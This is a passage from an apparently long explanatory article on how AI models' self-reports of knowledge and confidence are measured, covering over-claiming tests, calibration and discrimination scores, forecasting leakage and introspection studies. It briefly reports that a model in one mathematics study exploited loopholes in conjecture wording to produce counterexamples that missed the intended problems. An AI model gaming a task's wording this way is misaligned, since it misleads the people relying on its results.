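Planting a fact means retraining the model, which an evaluator using a commercial chatbot usually can't do. The evaluator can instead ask about facts with a public record. They then know the right answer but not whether the model's training data included it, so only the model's answers can show what it knows.

The benchmark by Qian and colleagues compares those answers with the model's claims. Its facts run from 1999 to 2026 and include US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, share prices and economic figures. One prompt asks only for the value. Another offers each possible value twice, once as known and once as a guess, so the model has to choose a value and say whether it knows it or is guessing, and can't just say that it doesn't know.

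A model can get many such questions right without remembering the answer. Unemployment barely moves from one month to the next, so repeating the previous month's figure often works. Qian and colleagues found that this would work for 47% of the numerical facts and left those out when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave equal weight to rises, cuts and months without a change. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores 33% on those questions instead of 78%.

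The table gives the results for four models. The last column compares only facts from the same period.

| Model | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't | Difference within the same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 29% | 28 points |

All four models were right more often when they claimed to know the answer, so the claims carry information, but some of it is about the facts' dates. A model could score well by claiming to know everything before 2020 and nothing after 2024, even if it couldn't tell which facts from a given period it had retained. Qian and colleagues therefore split the facts into short periods and measured the difference in accuracy within each one.

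For GPT-5, the difference shrinks from 34 points to 18, so almost half of its apparent self-knowledge was only a sense of which years it knows well. GPT-4o knew fewer of the facts than GPT-5 but was much better at telling which ones it knew. Its "I do not know" was also more accurate. When GPT-4o gave that answer, it got 34% of the facts right, compared with 61% for GPT-5 and about 27% for a guesser.

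GPT-5's "I do not know" is more reliable for facts from after the third quarter of 2024, when its accuracy dropped. It said it did not know any of these facts, and it answered only 33% of the questions about them correctly, which is near chance. It also said it did not know 46% of the earlier facts, but it answered 75% of the questions about those correctly. A researcher who kept only the facts GPT-5 denied knowing, in order to test its forecasts fairly, would still have mostly questions it could answer.

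The gap between what models claim to know and what they get right also depends on the type of fact. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For interest rate decisions, all four models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. The gap for prices may partly reflect the difference between recalling a value and recognising it among options. Qian and colleagues also warn that models might make different claims in their own words than when choosing from a list.

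Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's training cutoff, and others happened after every cutoff. The instruction should have made the models forecast both sets equally well, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the earlier events.

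The later events could have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered at least part of that period and GPT-5.1's did not. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have known about, so DeepSeek's lead in late 2024 looks like the result of knowledge left over from its training.

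Almost 99% of the written reasoning from models trained specifically to reason contained no reference to anything after the date in the instruction, yet those models kept a larger advantage than the others. Only the comparison with known outcomes showed that the models were still using what they knew about later events.

An evaluator can also know the right answer to a question about the model itself. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its weaker models, gave similar estimates. The recent models tended to underestimate their scores.

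Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. The models barely revised their estimates, and when they did, it was mostly because they had worked out their training cutoff and concluded that they must be a model released after it. He suggests that models may form their picture of themselves more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

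He labels the work "quick experimental results", and there is another possible explanation for them. A model might have a fair idea of what it can do but not know how that translates into points on Epoch's scale. Asking which of a fixed set of tasks it could complete would avoid this problem, because the answer key would then be a list of successes and failures. Unfamiliarity with the scale less easily explains the failure to learn from self-testing, since a model that had just solved a hard problem had new evidence about its own ability.

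### Invented items

When a model claims to know a fact from the public record, an evaluator has to test whether it knows the fact before calling the claim false. If the evaluator instead invents a bacterium and the model says it knows the species well, the evaluator already knows the claim is false. This is over-claiming, which means saying one knows something that does not exist or that one could not have learned.

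Psychologists developed the method for people. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names and terms from areas such as history, physics and popular culture. The researchers had made up 30 of these items, spread evenly across the subjects, to look plausible. A claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know an invented one is a false alarm.

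Counting only the hits would reward people who claim to know everything, and counting only the false alarms would reward people who claim to know nothing. Paulhus and colleagues therefore used both to calculate two scores. Accuracy is how well someone tells real items from invented ones, and bias is how readily they claim to know anything at all. Standard formulas are

accuracy = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and bias = [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

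where *H* is the share of real items that someone claims to know, *F* is the share of invented ones, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Here are the scores for three imaginary models, counting any degree of familiarity as a claim:

| Model | Hits (of 120 real items) | False alarms (of 30 invented items) | Accuracy | Bias |
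| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 108 (90%) | 12 (40%) | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 84 (70%) | 3 (10%) | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 72 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A claims to know the most real items, but model B is better at telling real items from invented ones. Model C claims to know most of the real items, and might look moderately well informed if the test had no invented ones. But it claims to know exactly the same share of the invented items, so its claims give no information about what it knows.

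When Paulhus and colleagues warned people that some items were fake, the scores remained valid. It is less certain that the bias score measures a tendency to misrepresent oneself. In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky compared 704 adults' descriptions of themselves with other evidence, including ratings by people who knew them, and found minimal support for that reading. The dispute matters less for language models, because an evaluator who wants to know how often a model falsely claims knowledge can count the false claims without explaining them.

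*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, applies the idea to language models. Models rate their knowledge of real and fictional bacteria as limited, intermediate or extensive. They can also answer "NA" in two of the three versions of the question. In the third, they must claim at least limited knowledge even of a species that doesn't exist, so "limited" is hardly over-claiming there, but "extensive" is.

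The difficulty of the test depends on how convincing the invented names are. Helmholtz HZI's *Understanding Fabrication* describes a set of 200 invented names, ranging from ones no biologist would accept, such as Silver Pine, to ones that follow every rule for naming bacteria, such as Luminaricella splendens. A model may reject Silver Pine only because it doesn't sound like a bacterium, but to reject Luminaricella splendens, the model needs some sign that the name is missing from what it has learned.

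The wording of the question probably matters too. "Have you heard of this species?" makes it easy to answer no, while "What does this species feed on?" presupposes that the species exists. If the species is invented, a model could correctly answer no to the first question and still make up a diet in reply to the second, which is the kind ordinary users mostly ask. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that don't exist, finds high rates of made-up answers even from advanced models.

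Invented items catch only false claims to know, so they can't detect GPT-5's tendency to deny knowledge it has. The real items on the list could reveal these denials, but only if the evaluator follows up each answer with questions about the item. A hit in the original questionnaire means only that someone claimed to know a real item, and the claim may be false.

An invented name can also become known once people write about it. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports giving the human questionnaire to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which scored perfectly on the first two rounds, so the study dropped the measure. The model may have been good at spotting fake terms, or its training data may have included text about the questionnaire's fake items, since the questionnaire dates from 1990. An evaluator can rule out the second explanation by inventing the names after the model's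 release and searching for each one to check that it doesn't already belong to something real.

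## Comparing stated confidence with results

If a model claims to know an invented bacterium, that one claim is enough to show that its self-report is wrong. Checking stated confidence takes many answers, because a model that says it is 70% sure has allowed for a mistake. An evaluator has to grade the answers and see how well the stated confidence matches the grades.

### Two properties that come apart

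Calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and discrimination means that it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can have either without the other, as three imaginary models show. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right. The next few paragraphs explain the scores in the last three columns.

| What the model says | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
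| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% on every right answer, 90% on every wrong one | 0.39 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 15% on the other 40 (6 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |

A model that always says 60%, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a model of this kind in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration is not enough. If a model instead says 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every mistake, but taking "90%" literally would mean trusting answers that are always wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for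 calibrated confidence, and its confidence became better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### The scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

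ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |*p̄<sub>b</sub>* − *ȳ<sub>b</sub>*|,

where *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in bin *b*, *p̄<sub>b</sub>* is their average stated probability and *ȳ<sub>b</sub>* is the share of them that are right. A score of 0 is perfect.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. For the model that says 95% or 90%, the ECE is 0.39 if the two values go into separate bins. If one bin holds everything from 90% up, the ECE is 0.33, because the average confidence is 93% and the accuracy is 60%. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put the same number of answers in each bin, so ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable.

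AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (*W* + *T*/2) / (*R* × *F*),

where *R* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong answers, *W* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and *T* is the number of ties. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only the order matters, so halving every stated probability would leave the AUROC as it was.

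Confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.7 are of limited use for filtering out wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them.

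The Brier score, the squared error that Li and colleagues used for forecasts, responds to both properties. With *p<sub>i</sub>* as the stated probability and *y<sub>i</sub>* as the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the formula is

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. To see why, suppose that a model's real chance of being right is *q* and it states *p*. Its expected score is

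*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the term *q*(1 − *q*), and the term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if the model states *q*. Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%. ECE isn't proper either, since a model can push it toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

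A single Brier score hides which property is at fault, so evaluators split it into three parts, known as the Murphy decomposition:

Brier score = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*)(*p̄<sub>b</sub>* − *ȳ<sub>b</sub>*)² − Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*)(*ȳ<sub>b</sub>* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*),

where *ȳ* is the overall share of right answers. In words, the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The split is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same stated probability.

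All three imaginary models have an uncertainty of 0.24. The one whose stated confidence is always 60% has a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its score stays at 0.24. The one whose stated confidence is either 90% or 15% has a resolution of 0.135, which lowers its score to 0.105. The one whose stated confidence is either 95% or 90% has the highest possible resolution, 0.24, but its reliability of 0.33 raises its score to 0.33.

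With real models, the split can reveal differences that ECE misses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among a model's repeated answers. The ECEs were 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The ECE comparison is rough because the two signals did not cover exactly the same questions. But Matta and colleagues found a similar advantage for agreement on 1,500 short factual questions. For a small reasoning model from Alibaba, agreement among 16 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.825, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC below 0.6.

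Comparing models with each other requires one more precaution, because a difference in accuracy alone can change a calibration score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) makes this argument in general terms. Suppose two models both say 90% whenever they are right and 70% whenever they are wrong. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0.16 and 0.40, even though they express confidence in the same way.

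### Nine solved conjectures out of 87

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, applied these scores to research mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of curved spaces using calculus) that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On August 12, 2026, it gave each conjecture a probability of success, and until September 1 it tried to prove or disprove them, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Because open conjectures have no answer key, a success required a proof or counterexample that passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. A separate check compared the formal statement with the original conjecture.

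Only 87 of the 100 problems count toward the comparison. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, two found by the model while compiling the list and six in published work. The researchers removed two more because the model had exploited conditions missing from the wording. One of these allowed a parameter to be zero, which makes its main equation trivially true, so the model's counterexample was correct but did not address the intended conjecture. Three others turned out not to state a clear true-or-false question.

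At least two of these exclusions depended on seeing the model's answers, which could have biased the results, but the exclusions made little difference. With all 100 problems and 13 successes, the Brier score is 0.346 instead of 0.351, the ECE is 0.494 instead of 0.513, and the AUROC is 0.709 instead of 0.714.

The model solved nine of the 87, a success rate of 0.103. Its average stated probability was 0.617, so it should have solved about 54. The ECE can be rebuilt from the five bands that the paper reports:

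| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Average stated | Success rate | Problems × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 20.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 10.80 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 9.31 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 3.60 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 44.66, and dividing by 87 gives 0.513. Since the model was overconfident in every band, 44.66 is also the predicted number of successes minus the actual number.

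The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% every time. Stating the overall success rate of 0.103 for every problem would have scored about 0.09, though this requires knowing the rate in advance. Using the bands, the score splits into a reliability of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.350, and the small remainder comes from differences in stated probability within each band. The score is therefore bad almost entirely because of miscalibration. The resolution is also small. Replacing every stated probability with the success rate of its band would give 0.083, hardly better than the 0.093 from stating the overall rate every time.

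The ranking looks better by AUROC. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the model gave the solved problem the higher probability in about 71% of them, counting ties as half. It gave an average probability of 70% to the problems it solved and 61% to the rest. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

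There were only nine successes, however, and five of them came from two groups of closely linked problems solved by the same arguments. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems with related ones kept together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). The model may also have worked harder on the problems it rated highly, and the paper does not report how much effort went into each. The model was undoubtedly overconfident. Its ability to rank the problems is only plausible, though it fits what Barkan and colleagues found on programming tasks.

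The model often treated partial progress as a proof. It assigned 85% confidence to a conjecture about a soap-film-like surface in curved space, then reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers but could not determine whether they held.

The list contained no forecast below 50%, so the study cannot show how accurate the model's low probabilities are. If the model almost always fails on problems it would rate at 10%, its confidence separates the problems it can solve from those it can't better across open problems in general than it did within this list. The model also chose the list itself, which favors problems it overrates. The conditions of the forecasts were vague too. The request mentioned one or two focused sessions, while the original list had a horizon of several weeks. A probability of success means little unless the forecast specifies the tools, the time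 and the point at which the model gives up.

### Judging an answer and predicting one

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra stated its confidence before it tried the problems. Most studies ask for confidence afterward, when the model can look at its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of Anthropic's models, distinguished confidence before answering from confidence afterward.

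"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" uses two measures of confidence. P(True) applies to an answer already given. The model sees a question and a proposed answer and chooses between "true" and "false", and P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", applies before an answer is given and is the model's estimate of the probability that it will answer correctly. The model's actual success rate on each question is the share of 30 sampled answers that were right.

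Anyone can judge whether George Washington was the first US president, whichever model proposed the answer, because that is a fact about the world, but whether a particular model will get the question right is a fact about that model.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) in the largest model (52 billion parameters) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. P(True) also improved on short-answer questions when the model first saw five of its own attempts, perhaps because disagreement among them suggests that an answer may be wrong.

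To get P(IK), the researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of the model's answers to each trivia question that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. It also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

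On other tasks, the trivia-trained P(IK) was often better at ranking questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly than at estimating those probabilities. For arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.928 but its Brier score was 0.194. After training on several kinds of task, including arithmetic, the AUROC rose only to 0.987 while the Brier score fell to 0.042. The trivia-trained version had therefore ranked the arithmetic problems nearly correctly but given inaccurate probabilities. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, that version gave low probabilities for almost every passage and had an AUROC of only 0.606.

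The share of right answers is not always a good measure of knowledge, either. When asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

P(True) comes from the model's output probabilities and P(IK) from an added component. The model states neither, and users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see them. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the added component. Researchers in most recent studies just ask the model for a number.

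### Results from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

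Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. At the other end, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

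A well-calibrated model can still score worse than that random-guessing baseline if it discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.21 is worse than the random guesser's. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly miscalibrated, though, because it scores above 0.25, which no calibrated model can do. The paper also argues that accuracy and calibration diverge, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. But that model's Brier score matches the best one to three decimal places, and the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone.

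The strong models usually reported 25% confidence on questions whose answers nobody could know, but they were right far more often than that. They may have guessed based on which colors are likely for a kiosk and not accounted for how much this helped. GPT-5 similarly reported not knowing economic facts that it could pick out from a list.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, of which they solved about 59%, and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

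Logic puzzles differ from science questions in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they had reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, and the actual probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%.

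Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too weakly to difficulty. If so, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even in a model that isn't overconfident or underconfident in general. A model reported to be "overconfident by nine points" might therefore have come out underconfident on easier questions. The conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted were extremely hard, so this effect may explain part of the very large gap between its stated confidence and its results.

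Models that reason in writing before answering did much better on LifeEval. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Expected calibration error averaged 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. The other six models also gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their reports, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Some models may have learned the life tables in training, which would make the task easier than most.

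The study kept only questions that every model had answered in the required form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. It also dropped 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Those are knowledge reports too, but a test that accepts only numbers can't measure their accuracy.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that it was right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Across six open models, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. When the models chose from a scale of phrases running from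 "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. The percentage stated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also higher for answers that appeared to be its own, by 11 points.

In this experiment, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as if the model had given it, so three out of four of these answers were wrong. Treating an answer as well-founded because the model gave it would be a mistake here, though it might be reasonable in ordinary use. On questions without listed options, the difference was smaller, averaging 8 to 17 percentage points depending on the test. The researchers recommend presenting an answer as the user's when asking a model how confident it is.

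Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100% if the numbers are probabilities. The total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model into an assistant raised its accuracy by 3.7 points but its ECE by 13 points. This is compatible with the earlier finding, from *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, that stated confidence tells right answers from wrong ones only after fine-tuning, because that finding concerns discrimination and ECE measures calibration. Fine-tuning could easily teach a model to sound more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, while also teaching it to sound too confident overall.

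### Confidence shown by delegating

A model's stated percentage may largely reflect how people usually talk about being sure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking models for one. He borrowed an idea from research on animals, which can't state a probability but can decline a trial when unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone. It then gets the same questions again and decides whether to answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose record on other questions it has seen. The team's goal is to get as many right as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it got right in the test and pass the rest to the teammate.

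A model could also choose to answer mostly the questions it gets right by passing on those that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, question length, human difficulty ratings where they existed and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many models still showed a weak connection between being right in the test and choosing to answer. The highest partial correlation (the correlation that remains after the controls) among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3.

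Some of the weakness comes from the measure. If a model is confident but wrong, a choice based on its confidence won't match its test results. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman therefore also compared the choice to delegate with how evenly the model had spread those probabilities over the options in the test. The partial correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The test results were also inconsistent, since models changed their answers nearly 30% of the time on the questions they didn't delegate.

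Models also differ in how sure they need to be before answering. Nearly all of OpenAI's models answered too often, even when the teammate had a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same game, found that xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often instead. This tendency is like the bias that the over-claiming questionnaire measures in people. A model can have useful information about what it knows but fail to benefit from it because it requires too much or too little confidence before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

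The models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated questions that called for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions in the first test. Without those earlier results for comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken the delegation for caution based on self-knowledge.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test and states that the model's previous answer was wrong, without showing that answer. If the model can work out what it would have said, it should give a different answer. Rewording a prompt can itself change the answer, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a version that instead described the previous answer as "lost in transmission".

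Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at most about half as often as perfect anticipation would require. Ackerman then checked whether they could have done this by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Among the models whose output probabilities he could inspect, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 gave results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies explained. The models in these games date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better, so current models may well score higher.

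### What calibration cannot settle

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If it got all 50 chemistry questions right but only 30 of the 50 law questions, it is calibrated on the whole set, but a lawyer who relies on its stated confidence will get wrong answers 40% of the time. Matta and colleagues show that the same can happen with any way of dividing the questions. An evaluator can check the subsets that matter to the user, but each subset has fewer answers to estimate accuracy from, and there is always a finer division that nobody has checked.

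Calibration cannot show whether any single report of confidence is accurate. If a model says it is 80% sure about a contract clause, a good record on other questions makes that number more believable, but the answer will be either right or wrong, and both are consistent with 80%. A single result can refute only a claim of complete certainty. LifeEval can compare each stated confidence with a true probability taken from life tables, but that probability describes how people's ages at death vary. No table gives the chance that a particular model has remembered a clause correctly.

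A model can also be calibrated if its confidence reflects only how hard each topic is. Suppose it answers 100 questions about capital cities and 100 about old share prices, and gets 90 capitals and 30 prices right. If it gives 90% confidence for every capital and 30% for every price, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81, which is higher than the average in the literature. Within either topic, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. This is why Qian and colleagues compared models' claims with their accuracy within short periods.

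Dividing questions by topic or date removes only the kinds of difficulty that the evaluator thought of. Kadavath and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. They selected the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. If P(IK) measured only how hard a question is in general, both models should give roughly the same values to each group. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own group and 41% on A's. P(IK) therefore carried some information about the particular model, but a difference of about six points is small for questions that one model could answer and the other could not.

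## Whether a report is about this model or about AI models in general

Suppose a chatbot says that it would probably get a seven-digit multiplication wrong if it had to answer at once. It is right, but a different chatbot, or anyone who has read about chatbots, could have said the same thing. The model may have had no information about itself beyond the fact that it is a chatbot. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) carried only a little information about the particular model, so a lot of a model's apparent self-knowledge might be of this kind.

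Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an equally informed outsider could not get as easily. To test for it, an evaluator can compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. Say model A has answered 100 questions and the evaluator has graded them. The evaluator asks A, in new conversations, which ones it would get right, asks the outsider which ones A would get right, and scores both sets of predictions against A's grades. If A and the outsider each make 75 correct predictions, A's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. If A makes 75 and the outsider only 60, privileged access is one possible explanation for the difference.

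The words "as easily" are needed because an outsider with a copy of A could run it and look. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, similarly defines introspection as a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation. The researchers had models reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

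### Observers who guessed as the subjects did

The comparison with outsiders comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The researchers then showed the description to the other students and asked what effect it would have had. Their guesses closely matched the reports of the students who had read it in the extract.

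Nisbett and Wilson point to the same pattern in earlier experiments by Latané and Darley. People were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, but they insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

If the students had been reporting something they observed in themselves, they should have done better than people who had nothing to observe. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses with general theories about what causes what. Such reports are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to be correct in that case.

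In both examples, the subjects and the observers were wrong, so they probably relied on the same beliefs, but this can't show that people who report correctly rely on them too. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations where they expected mistakes, and they admit that the students may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. The studies are about why people responded as they did, not whether they knew some fact, so the method is the useful part for knowledge reports.

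### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Looking Inward*. For example, they asked a model to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and recorded its answer, "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked the model to predict the second character of its answer to that prompt, which was "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the answer could just answer the original question.

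Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On tasks that neither had seen in this training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time, so the gap wasn't just because one model was better at predicting. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap, since its accuracy leveled off at about 35%.

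In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were predictions. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35% of the time and the old behavior 22% of the time.

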